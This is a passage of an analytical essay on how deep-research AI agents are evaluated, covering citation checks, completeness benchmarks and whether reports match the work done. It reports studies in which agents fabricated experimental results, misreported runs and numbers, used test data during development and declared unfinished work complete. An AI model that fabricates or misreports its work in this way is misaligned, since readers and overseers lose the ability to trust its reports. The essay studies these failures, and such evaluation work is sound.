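| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6 | 50.3 | 27.1 | 80.1 | 11.2 |
| You.com ARI | 62.9 | 39.3 | 96.8 | 0.0 | Not given |
| You.com Deep Research | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.5 | 63.1 | 19.6 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2 | 62.1 | 13.2 | 94.8 | 0.0 |
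| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 | 63.1 | 5.6 |

Both ends of the range of unsupported statements, 12.5% to 97.5%, are doubtful. GPT-5's thoroughness, its share of relevant statements and its share of necessary sources are all exactly 87.5%, and its unsupported rate is exactly the remaining 12.5%, although these figures measure different things. Similarly, 37.15% of the statements from You.com's ARI mode were relevant and 62.85% of those were unsupported, which add up to 100%. These matches look more like a calculation or copying error than a coincidence.

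Perplexity's 97.5% rate of unsupported statements is hard to reconcile with the other figures in its column. Its reports averaged about six citations, and if 58% of those were accurate, a typical report had three or four supported statements. But its reports averaged only about seven relevant statements, and if 97.5% of those were unsupported, only about one report in six would contain a relevant statement with support. Most of the accurate citations would have to be on statements that the judge had set aside as irrelevant. Averaging percentages over many reports could explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

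The support matrix also depends heavily on the judge. On 100 pairs of statements and sources, its labels correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If the judge and the annotators had each marked half of the pairs as supported, that correlation would mean they agreed on 81% of them. An error rate of about one in five is acceptable for comparing products whose scores are far apart, but too high for ranking products with similar scores.

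The program could not read about 15% of the web pages, often because of paywalls, and the team left those sources out. A statement supported only by a subscription medical journal would therefore count as unsupported. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this problem by using the copies of pages that the agent retrieved, but this requires the agent's logs, which commercial products rarely provide.

The paper by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also has smaller problems. It gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in the text and 50.3% in the table. Its measure of how many sources a report needs also rests on a mathematical mistake. The measure is meant to find the smallest set of sources that together support every supportable statement, which is a set-cover problem. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues say they solve it by finding a minimum vertex cover, which is a different task. If you draw a line between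 each statement and each source that supports it, a minimum vertex cover is the smallest set of statements and sources that touches every line.

If five sources each support the same single statement, one source is enough to cover it. But the smallest vertex cover is the statement itself, which touches all five lines linking it to the sources, so the cover contains no sources. The paper's worked example contains the same confusion, giving sources 1, 2 and 3 as a vertex cover even though they do not touch the line between statement 1 and source 4. The figures for necessary sources are therefore best set aside, but the error does not affect citation accuracy, thoroughness or the unsupported rate.

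### One-sided and "overconfident" answers

For the debate questions, the team labelled each statement as for, against or neutral towards the view implied by the question. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. Five of the six deep research modes gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of the questions, while the sixth, You.com's ARI mode, gave none.

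A long report counts as balanced if it contains even one sentence of opposing argument. The questions, however, are slanted. One of them is "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer that gives only reasons for that position does what the user requested. Still, the team found that GPT-5's agent gave one-sided answers to both versions of the same debate, each time favouring the view in the question. A person who doesn't realise that their question is slanted might take such a report for the state of the evidence.

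The rate of "overconfident" answers was below 20% for every deep research mode with a reported figure, compared with 82% for Perplexity's ordinary search mode and 71% for GPT-4.5 with search. The team presents this as a relative strength of research agents, but its definition of "overconfident" is unusual. An answer counted only if it was one-sided and a judge model rated its tone 5 on a scale of 1 to 5.

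An answer therefore does not count as overconfident if it is one-sided but scores 4, or if it scores 5 but includes even one opposing sentence. Under this definition, none of Copilot's answers were overconfident, although about 95% were one-sided, because none of the one-sided answers scored 5.

The measure cannot show calibration, because the audit did not check whether any answer was right. An agent could have a rate of zero and still be wrong in most of its moderately confident claims, and an agent that states one side of a question with complete confidence could be correct. The low rates do suggest that research agents used less emphatic language than the search products, which matters for how people read their answers.

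### A true claim with the wrong citation

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) records separate verdicts on whether a claim's citations support it and whether the claim is correct. The citation verdict uses only the sources that the report attached to the claim, while the factual verdict can also use evidence from a further search. The checker settles the citation verdict before that search begins and cannot revise it afterwards, so that good evidence found elsewhere does not excuse a bad citation.

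If a report cites Meyer's dosage paper for a 30% figure that the paper does not support, the citation fails, even if a search finds a large trial that reports 30%. If the report copies a figure that Meyer miscalculated, the citation passes, but the figure fails the fact check. A source that the checker cannot open counts as insufficient material, not as evidence against the claim.

In one of the team's cases, on removing alcohol from wine, Gemini's report described a machine called a spinning cone column, gave its operating temperatures, and said that it recovers the wine's aroma completely. The cited study was about GoLo, a different technology that has no moving parts and runs under different conditions. This citation would have passed a check that the page opened, or that it was about removing alcohol from wine.

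Wu and colleagues tested nine systems from autumn 2026 on 40 tasks. ChatGPT's deep research, running on GPT-6, scored highest for evidence, at 86 out of 100, followed by Meituan's LongCat at 84 and Kimi at 77. Claude scored 70, Gemini 46 and Qwen 40. These scores combine the quality of the sources with how well they support the report. The checker also examines only selected claims that could affect the result, so a score of 86 does not mean that 86% of citations were sound. Wu and colleagues include members of Meituan's team, which is a reason for caution about LongCat's second place.

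The method also agreed with people least on evidence, matching a human reviewer's preference in 59% of 80 pairs of reports, compared with 79% on reasoning. Adding the source checks left agreement on overall quality unchanged, at 69 of the 80 pairs. The team found that the checks sometimes introduced mistakes, including lower scores for reports whose sources the checker could not reach, despite the rule against this. Separating the two verdicts is sound, but it still depends on a language model applying the distinction correctly.

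### The KPMG report

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer experience and AI agents, *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*. In June 2026 GPTZero, which makes tools for detecting AI-written text and false references, published an investigation of the report, *Chasing the Hallucinations*. By GPTZero's count, quoted in Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI*, only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 could be matched to a real source but had a reworded title or made-up details, and the other 12 were too vague or flawed to identify.

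Most of these citations name a source that does not exist but resembles a real one. Rao and colleagues' method would have missed many of them because it tests web addresses and, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the citations often had none.

KPMG's AI report had problems beyond its references. In comments to the Financial Times, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways, the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service disputed its account of how they use AI (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation.

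How KPMG produced the report is less clear. GPTZero attributes the errors to AI, and much of the press coverage repeats this as fact. The errors are consistent with AI use, since language models often produce references with a slightly wrong title and plausible but false details. But careless people also misquote titles, and GPTZero sells the tool it used for the investigation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. Whether a research agent wrote any of the report is therefore unknown, so the case cannot count towards any product's error rate. The evidence that the case studies were wrong is stronger, because it comes from the organisations they describe.

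Other firms have faced findings like KPMG's. GPTZero has reported false citations in work by Deloitte and Ernst & Young. In August 2026, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* covered similar problems in several reports from PwC, where Onweller and colleagues work.

The KPMG report was public for more than seven months before GPTZero published its investigation. During that time, a research agent could have cited the report for a claim about how UBS uses AI that UBS says was wrong. The citation would have passed every test of support, because the source was real, the page opened and the text supported the claim. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns that people and AI systems treat such reports as authoritative and repeat their errors.

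## Whether the report leaves out what matters

Checking a report's claims and citations cannot reveal what it leaves out, such as a large fifth trial of tarovine that found no benefit. Every report leaves out nearly everything known about its subject, and most of that doesn't matter, so counting omissions requires first deciding what the report should have contained. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, raised this problem in an evaluation of OpenAI's deep research in February 2025, the month the product came out.

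An agent can cite sources accurately but cover less than other agents do. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of 100 research tasks, includes a citation test called FACT, in which a language model checks whether each statement in a report is supported by the web page cited for it. The cited pages supported 90% of the citations in Perplexity's reports, compared with 81% in Gemini's and 78% in OpenAI's. But Perplexity's reports scored lowest of the three for comprehensiveness and averaged 31 supported citations, while Gemini's averaged 111.

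Evaluators have judged whether a report is complete by comparing it with another report, with criteria written by experts, or with a map of what is known about the subject.

### Another report as the standard

The main score in *DeepResearch Bench*, called RACE, compares an agent's report with a reference report on the same task. A judge model draws up weighted criteria for the task under four headings: comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability. It grades both reports against them, and the final score is

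RACE score = 100 × agent's grade / (agent's grade + reference's grade)

A score of 50 therefore means the agent did as well as the reference. The references are reports that Gemini's research agent wrote in April 2025. In the original results, Gemini's agent scored 48.9 overall, OpenAI's 47.0 and Perplexity's 42.3. Perplexity's agent scored 40.7 for comprehensiveness, which means the judge gave its reports roughly 69% of the marks it gave the references.

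The formula's score does not show what both reports omit. Two reports that each earn 4 out of 10 produce a score of 50, and so do two that each earn 9. If Gemini's agent missed the fifth tarovine trial in April 2025, another agent can miss it too without scoring lower by comparison.

RACE also leaves little room for strong reports to score higher. If the reference earns 8 out of 10, a perfect report scores only 100 × 10/18, or 55.6. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, Meituan's agent scored 55.25 in September 2026, and the best of the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude products scored 54.95. The team used the benchmark's original references, which an AI system had written 17 months earlier. The agent's score could mean that its reports were nearly perfect, or only that they were somewhat better than those references.

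A reference written by people avoids some of this. *Deep FinResearch Bench* compares agents' investment reports with professional analysts' reports on the same companies at about the same dates. The researchers, who work at JPMorganChase, had a model extract the structure of the analysts' reports and put it into the agents' instructions, so the agents knew which sections a professional would include. Even so, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), four agents from 2025 scored between 2.00 and 2.09 for comprehensiveness, while the analysts at one firm averaged 2.73. The gap was wider for analytical depth, which covers causes, uncertainty and counterarguments, with the analysts averaging 3.73 and the agents 2.40 to 3.00.

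Part of the difference may come from analysts' access to proprietary data that a web search will not find. The analysts' own 2.73 is also a reason not to treat a single human report as complete.

*RubricAtlas* (2026) reduces the dependence on any one reference by collecting the analyses that recur across many expert reports on different subjects and turning them into checks. Each new report gets a profile of the analyses it completes and the ones it lacks. The researchers tested this method with controlled deletions. If someone removes the section on side effects from a report about tarovine, a working measure of completeness should mark that section as missing and change nothing else in the profile. Few other evaluations of completeness include such a direct check that the score responds to an omission.

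### Criteria written by experts

A rubric lists the requirements one by one, so a grader can see what a report is missing as well as how much. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had experts write more than 2,500 criteria for just over 100 requests. Some criteria cover what the request explicitly asks for, and others cover what an expert would expect anyway. For example, a clinic manager who asks whether tarovine prevents migraine would also want to know about its side effects.

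Leading agents from Google and OpenAI met less than 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed implicit context and reasoned poorly about material they had already found. More searching will not fix omissions caused by poor reasoning, such as when an agent has an important trial in its notes but fails to see that it matters.

A report's score depends on how the grader treats partial success. *ResearchRubrics* uses both a three-level scale (satisfied, partly satisfied, not satisfied) and a strict version in which partly satisfied counts as a failure. Suppose a report fully satisfies six of ten equally weighted criteria and partly satisfies two more. It scores 60% on the strict version, but 70% if partial success earns half credit.

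Perplexity built its benchmark, *DRACO* (2026), from requests that people sent to its research agent in September and October 2025. The company sampled 1,000 hard requests, using signs that the user was unhappy with the previous answer as a proxy for difficulty. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific, for instance by adding the user's profession or a range of years. The team then chose 100 tasks in ten fields from these requests.

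For each task, an expert drafted a rubric with a language model's help, and a second expert proposed revisions. The team then ran Perplexity's agent on the task. If the agent scored above 90%, the team sent the rubric back to the first expert as too lenient, or the task as too easy. This happened with about 45% of tasks. The finished rubrics contain 39 weighted criteria on average. About 20 concern factual accuracy, nine the breadth and depth of the analysis, six presentation and five citations.

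DRACO's label "factual accuracy" is misleading. Nearly all of the 20 criteria under it are facts that the report must state correctly, so a report can fail them by leaving a fact out as well as by getting it wrong. A low score may therefore reflect omissions, and it is not comparable with the share of false claims that a claim-by-claim check finds.

Around a tenth of the criteria carry negative weights, for faults such as unsupported claims. The score is

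DRACO score = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

with anything below zero counted as zero. "Meeting" a negative criterion means committing the fault. Missing a required fact costs a report at most 20 points, whereas dangerous medical advice can cost 500. That is a sensible penalty for dangerous advice, but it makes even the most serious omission cheap unless an expert foresaw it and wrote a negative criterion for it.

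Perplexity's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, came first with 70.5%. The next research agents were Gemini's with 59.0% and OpenAI's, running on o3, with 52.1%. Perplexity's agent also led in every category of criteria, including factual accuracy and citations. Claude Opus 4.6 with ordinary search and programming tools scored 59.8%, so Perplexity's software seems to have added about 11 points.

Perplexity ranks its own product first, which invites suspicion, though two of its choices should have put that product at a disadvantage. It picked requests that had followed disappointing answers from its own system, and it tightened the rubrics on which its own agent did well. But the tasks also came from its own customers, whose needs its developers know best. Perplexity's margins of error, under half a point, cover only repeated grading and not the choice of 100 tasks. Rewriting the requests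 to be more specific may also have made them easier, since implicit context was one of the things that agents missed most on ResearchRubrics.

*DeepResearch Bench II* takes its 9,430 criteria, each testing one small point, from articles that experts had already written. This gives the criteria a firm basis, but an article contains some details that another expert would have left out. A report shouldn't lose marks for omitting those details, or for lacking a fact that no one could have found. When the LongCat team made similar criteria from review articles to train its own models, it searched for each required fact with the original article removed from the results, and kept a criterion only if other pages fully supported it.

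The same team's September 2026 tests cover three of these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Source of the standard | LongCat | Best of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench (RACE) | Reports by Gemini's agent | 55.25 | 54.95 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Criteria taken from expert articles | 51.35 | 48.18 |
| ResearchRubrics | Criteria written by experts for the request | 79.83 | 74.21 |

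Meituan ran these tests on its own product, so its narrow lead deserves little weight. The difference between the rows is more informative, because the same agent met about 80% of what experts asked for on one benchmark and about half on the other. The benchmarks differ in both their tasks and their standards, and a completeness score always depends on whoever set the standards as well as on the agent.

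Developers also use rubrics in training. The LongCat report describes training models on tasks with rubrics, and OpenAI's description of its first research agent mentions training on open-ended tasks graded with rubrics. Agents trained this way may improve more at covering what rubric writers tend to ask for than at noticing important facts that nobody put in a rubric.

### A map of the subject

Experts are slow and expensive, and a flat list of criteria cannot show whether a report skipped a whole side of the subject or merely treated every side briefly. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, build their standard from the links between Wikipedia articles instead. The construction has four steps:

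1. They choose two starting articles in each of 24 fields and follow links outwards for up to three steps. The result is a tree in which each link stands for a relation between two things.
2. Claude Opus 4.8 selects three groups of ten branches from each tree. Each group becomes one test case, which makes 144 in all.
3. The same model writes a natural research question for each group without listing what the answer should contain.
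4. It also writes one criterion for every link, asking whether the report covers that relation.

If the starting article were about migraine, one branch might lead to triptans, a class of drugs, and from there to serotonin, the chemical messenger whose receptors they act on. An agent sees only the question, and a judge then marks its report against the hidden criteria. There are 44,102 criteria, about 306 per case, and the judge gives no credit for covering one only partly.

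Breadth measures how many of the ten branches the report covers and how well, with each branch weighted equally. Depth measures how far the report follows a chain of related facts. A report that mentions serotonin but not triptans gets only partial credit for serotonin. The overall score is the square root of breadth times depth, which lowers the score of a report that does much better on one than the other. A report with 80% breadth and 20% depth scores 40%, compared with a plain average of 50%.

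| Agent | Overall | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with search | 57.0% | 53.1% | 61.9% |
| Grok 4.5 with search | 51.0% | 49.1% | 53.7% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 49.5% | 45.8% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 47.8% | 43.1% | 54.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 46.1% | 40.0% | 54.1% |
| Qwen Deep Research | 35.2% | 29.3% | 43.4% |

OpenAI's o3 agent and Perplexity's agent are almost equal in depth, but the o3 agent covers more of the branches. All 16 agents in the full test scored higher for depth than for breadth. The depth formula gives the most weight to each report's best branches, so these scores don't show that agents favor depth over breadth.

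The test also takes its criteria from Wikipedia, which gives an obvious advantage to agents that read it. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% in a separate setup that let it search only a fixed copy of Wikipedia, though the two setups differ in other ways. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the branches and wrote the criteria, and a later Claude model ranked first. The two models may tend to include similar points.

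The larger difficulty is that a link between two articles does not make a relation important. Few readers would want a report that covered all 306 relations. A short report with the five facts a clinic manager needs for a decision would be more useful to that manager than a long one that covered 60% of the tree. DRBench Pro is good at showing which parts of a subject a report left out, but someone still has to judge whether the question required covering them.

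### Good scores for incomplete reports

*ClaimProbe* (August 2026) shows how badly a rubric score can track omission. Reports can leave out key evidence and credit claims to the wrong sources while their rubric scores stay stable. Its alternative measure, necessary-fact recall, starts from the facts that an answer needs:

necessary-fact recall = necessary facts that the report states / all necessary facts

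If the tarovine question has ten necessary facts and the report states seven, recall is 70%. As with a rubric, the score depends heavily on who writes the list, but the list is shorter than a rubric, and good layout or style cannot make up for a missing fact.

The same paper tests a remedy called ClaimWriter, which drafts a report from facts that are each linked to their source, rather than from loose notes. This cut hallucination by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5 and raised recall by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7.

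The upper figure, a 1.7-fold rise in recall, is possible only if recall began at 59% or lower, since it cannot exceed 100%. The ordinary reports in that comparison must therefore have left out at least two-fifths of the necessary facts. Hirsch and colleagues' work on agents' notes gives reason to expect that facts will be lost between the search and the draft. Keeping facts attached to their sources probably helps by reducing that loss, but it can't supply facts that the agent never found. The paper that introduced ClaimWriter also introduced the recall measure, so an evaluation by another team would be stronger evidence.

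### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models received 11 tasks, including writing short research reports, planning research and investigating data centres. Each model had roughly the background information a new employee would get, its own workspace, and one attempt without human help.

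*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored models' work against the standard that Epoch applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. The missing third may be the hardest part, so this score doesn't mean that the models were two-thirds of the way to an acceptable report. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision.

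A November round tested newer models, again with grading by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

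On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A report that gives a key finding one line on its ninth page would meet a criterion that only requires a mention, but a reader who stops at the summary would still miss the finding.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent that can't recognize a better report is unlikely to notice what its own leaves out, so having it review its own draft, though easy, may not fix omissions.

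Epoch's tasks are few and come from one organisation with particular habits, so the percentages would not apply to a hospital or a law firm. But unlike in any of the larger benchmarks, the people who set the standard would also use the work, so they know which omissions would make it useless to them.

### A misleading report made of true sentences

Suppose a report on tarovine says that four randomised trials compared the drug with placebo, that migraine days fell in all four, that the average reduction was 30%, and that these trials support using tarovine. Every sentence is true, and every citation is correct. But the four trials had 800 patients in total, and the report omits a fifth trial that had 1,200 patients and found no effect. Weighted by number of patients, the five trials suggest a reduction of 12%.

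This report gets a perfect score on both a claim-by-claim check and a citation check. The one-sidedness measure that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used for debate questions would not reliably flag it either, because a single sentence about nausea could count as the other side.

RACE would penalise the omission only if the judge's criteria included the fifth trial and the reference report covered it. On a rubric like DRACO's with positive weights totalling 200, missing a fact worth 20 points would lower an otherwise perfect score to 90%. If an expert had also written a negative criterion worth 50 points for recommending the drug without mentioning the largest trial, the score would fall to 65%. Necessary-fact recall would be 90% if the trial were the only one of ten listed facts missing from the report. On a map with 306 relations, the trial would account for at most one link.

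All of these scores count the fifth trial as one missing item among many, although including it would cut the estimated benefit by more than half. A better way to weigh an omission is to add the missing fact and check whether the conclusion changes. An omitted detail such as the colour of the tablets would then carry no weight. This test still requires someone who knows that the fifth trial exists.

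Examining a report's argument is not enough to find what the report leaves out. The argument about tarovine is reasonable given the four trials it mentions, but it is flawed because it omits other evidence. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the logical quality of research reports, and *RubricAtlas* keeps the validity of arguments separate from completeness because its general rules for judging arguments need more validation. Both are right to assess logic separately.

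In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The 22% figure was accurate, but a reader who didn't know about the limit would have blamed the models for a mistake in the experiment.

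## Whether the report matches the work that was done

A report is faithful to the work if it describes the experiments the agent ran and gives the numbers they produced. A faithful report can still reach a false conclusion if the experiment was badly designed.

Suppose an agent pools the data from the tarovine trials with its own code and writes that the drug reduced monthly migraine days by 30%. That figure could misrepresent the work in three ways:

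- Fabrication: no run produced the number. Perhaps the code crashed and the agent wrote 30% because it looked plausible.
- Misattribution: a run produced the number, but for something else, such as a single trial or the share of patients who felt sick.
- Selective reporting: the agent analysed the data in twelve ways and reported only the one that gave 30%.

An editor has to remove a fabricated number but can often correct a misattributed one using the agent's files. A selectively reported number is accurate, but the report also needs the results the agent left out.

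### Invented results in 2025

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave agents research topics from workshops at machine-learning conferences. For the experiments, they ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ten selected tasks. A judge with access to the code and logs found that the reported results in eight of the ten came from synthetic or placeholder data.

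According to the paper's abstract, this was true in 80% of cases. The study covered only ten tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. It also tested only one agent, which is now several generations old.

The logs show that when an experiment failed because of a code error or missing software, the agent generated plausible results and used them in place of real ones. It did this rather than stop or report the failure, even when it was instructed not to fabricate results.

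Human reviewers caught some of these cases. One noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 where chance should give about 0.5. But the reviewers worked mainly from the papers, and the judge found more cases because it also had the code. Clear writing did not mean that the experiments were sound. When three models did everything from generating the idea to writing the paper, the judges scored their papers between 7.4 and 7.8 out of 10 for clarity, but about 3.4 to 4.1 for soundness.

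Lu and colleagues instructed the AI Scientist to use only real results. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) found that the system had produced papers with hallucinated numbers and with experiments that did not support the conclusions, according to the summary in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026).

### Fifteen problems set by scientists

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) describes a harder test of much newer agents. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, choosing work that an agent could do entirely by computer. The follow-ups cover fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

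The scientists also said what a good follow-up paper would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into detailed instructions and grading criteria, and the scientists made 112 edits to them.

Nine agents each attempted all 15 directions, producing 135 papers. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, substantial computing power, internet access and unlimited time. When an agent stopped, the software restarted it up to five times so that it could review and improve its work. The instructions stated all the conditions in advance, including that every number in the agent's paper must trace to a logged result.

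Lee and colleagues assessed each submission on three conditions:

1. Integrity: the work contains no fabrication or unverifiable claims.
2. Completeness: the paper, code and records include everything the instructions require.
3. Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

Under strict grading, a submission passes a condition only if it meets every criterion for that condition. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission four times, and a criterion counted as met only if the judge marked it as met in at least three of the four gradings.

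None of the 135 papers met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. Only one, by GPT-6 Astra, was both honest and complete, but it did not meet the scientist's standard.

| Agent | Papers passing integrity (of 15) | Integrity criteria met | Completeness and sufficiency criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
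| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

Under strict grading, a paper failed if it missed any one of its roughly 18 integrity criteria. An agent with an independent 98% chance of meeting each criterion would therefore pass on only about 70% of its papers. But this strictness does not explain the zeros in the table. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria, GPT-6 Astra passed on 13 papers and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on nine each, while the other six agents still passed on none.

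The integrity failures fall into seven groups, and one paper can appear in several.

| Integrity failure | Papers (of 135) |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Use of the final test data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported results for the existing method used as a baseline | 15 |
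| Results typed into the program and presented as computed | 2 |

These groups account for at most two of GPT-6 Astra's four failures. A two–two split among the judge's gradings counted as a failure, which may explain the others.

The last row is the closest to what Claude Code did in 2025. Eight cases in ten and two in 135 can't be compared directly because the tasks, computing power and definitions differ, but blatant invention seems to have become rarer.

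More often, agents described work that resembled what they had done but didn't match it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues quote the judge's notes on one agent that wrote that it had trained a model for 400 rounds when the logs showed 320. Another reported ten repeats of an experiment when it had run nine, and a third described a model term that its final simulation never applied. A reader with only the agent's paper would have no reason to doubt these statements.

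A paper can report its work faithfully and still be poor science, as GPT-6 Astra's 11 passes on integrity show. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt the research behind two unpublished conference papers and asked the original authors to assess the results. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but the outcome was the same in both.

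### A judge that also competed

GPT-6 Astra both took this test and graded it. It came first on integrity, and another OpenAI model came second. Lee and colleagues compared the judge with human experts by showing papers by three of the agents to the original authors. The judge agreed with all 41 of the experts' points about whether the papers had achieved their goals. But Lee and colleagues did not ask the experts about integrity, so this agreement does not confirm the 114 integrity failures.

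Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a rival model, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 of them on integrity, including seven that the official judge had failed. The official judge had passed six, one of which Claude Opus 5.5 failed.

Both judges found the fewest integrity failures in papers by OpenAI's agents, followed by Anthropic's and then the agents built on open models. Because Claude Opus 5.5, a competitor's model, also put OpenAI's agents first, favouritism by GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to be the main reason for their lead. Claude Opus 5.5 was also a contestant. It was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra, and the gap between the two judges was widest for Anthropic's agents, though not by more than chance could explain.

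The overall pass rate is less certain than the order. If Claude Opus 5.5 had reversed verdicts at the same rates across all 135 papers, about 51 would have passed instead of 21, and more than 60% would still have failed. This estimate is rough because the researchers deliberately included papers that had passed in the sample of 30, and had the second judge grade most of the sample only once. They also did not check which judge agreed more closely with human experts on the disputed criteria.

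### "41/41" runs complete

The restarts gave the agents several chances to find their own mistakes. To see why the agents missed so many, Lee and colleagues examined the logs of 64 runs for three behaviours they had defined beforehand. Claude Opus 5 made a first pass, then three of the researchers reviewed its findings and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

In 58 of the 64 runs, the agent showed lenient self-verification, meaning it treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34 runs, it noticed that it had not met a requirement but wrote about the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21, it replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

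The paper says these runs cover all nine agents, but its list of cases includes only seven and leaves out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three best on integrity. Parts of the text also still describe an earlier set of 105 papers. The finding of lenient self-verification in 58 of 64 runs may therefore not apply to the strongest agents. The other six runs all came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 12 runs in the sample.

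In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two values of a setting, 6 and 7, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included these families only at 7. The agent then wrote another program to confirm that every run had finished. This program took its list of runs from the launcher instead of the plan, so it reported "41/41" runs complete even though the runs at 6 were missing.

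Four planned runs had never started, so a count against the plan would have given 41 out of 45. The program the agent used for checking could find runs that had crashed, but not runs missing from the launcher's list. The agent kept relying on it in later reviews, so further checks repeated the error.

Other agents checked a paper's form and treated that as evidence about its content. Claude Opus 4.8 declared a table of features complete, and its automated scans for formatting errors and leftover placeholders found no problems. More than 500 steps later, it noticed that the table listed only 17 of the 27 features. Claude Opus 5 found that the introduction to its paper praised a method for making a distinction that, according to the paper's own results, the method could not make. The agent observed that every number in the paper was traceable, so checking the numbers alone would not have revealed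 the contradiction.

Some agents later corrected the errors they had missed, so the 58 runs are not a count of dishonest reports. A report can also still be faithful when the agent gives up on a requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that missed its main target and did worse than the existing method on three further materials. It stopped trying to improve the method and reported these results in its paper. The scientist would be right to reject that work, but readers of the paper would know what had happened.

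### Numbers in the wrong place

To investigate where unsupported numbers come from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from a sample of 18 submissions by hand, comparing each with the agent's files. Forty-five were settings or other numbers that were not results. Of the remaining 211, 158 traced to the right result, 47 appeared in the files only as something else, and six did not appear in the available files at all.

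The sample overrepresented numbers that an automatic checker had already certified. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers appeared somewhere in the files but in the wrong place. In the part of the sample held back for a final test, roughly three in ten numbers lacked support after the same correction.

Some errors look like simple mix-ups. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for the agent's method, but in the files this was the baseline's score. Another presented a standard deviation, which measures spread, as an average error. In other cases, an agent reported the result of a single run as the mean of several.

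Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misattribution is the typical failure and that fabrication is less common. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the agents' files contain so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere in them. When the researchers made numbers from the papers wrong by adding seven to the last decimal place, then searched the files for the altered values, they still found 88% of them.

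If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, a search with that success rate would still find about 47 of them in the files, the same number that the annotators labelled as coming from the wrong place. The comparison is rough, because the altered values were close to real ones and longer numbers are less likely to match by chance. But a count of matches alone cannot show whether the numbers were misattributed or fabricated.

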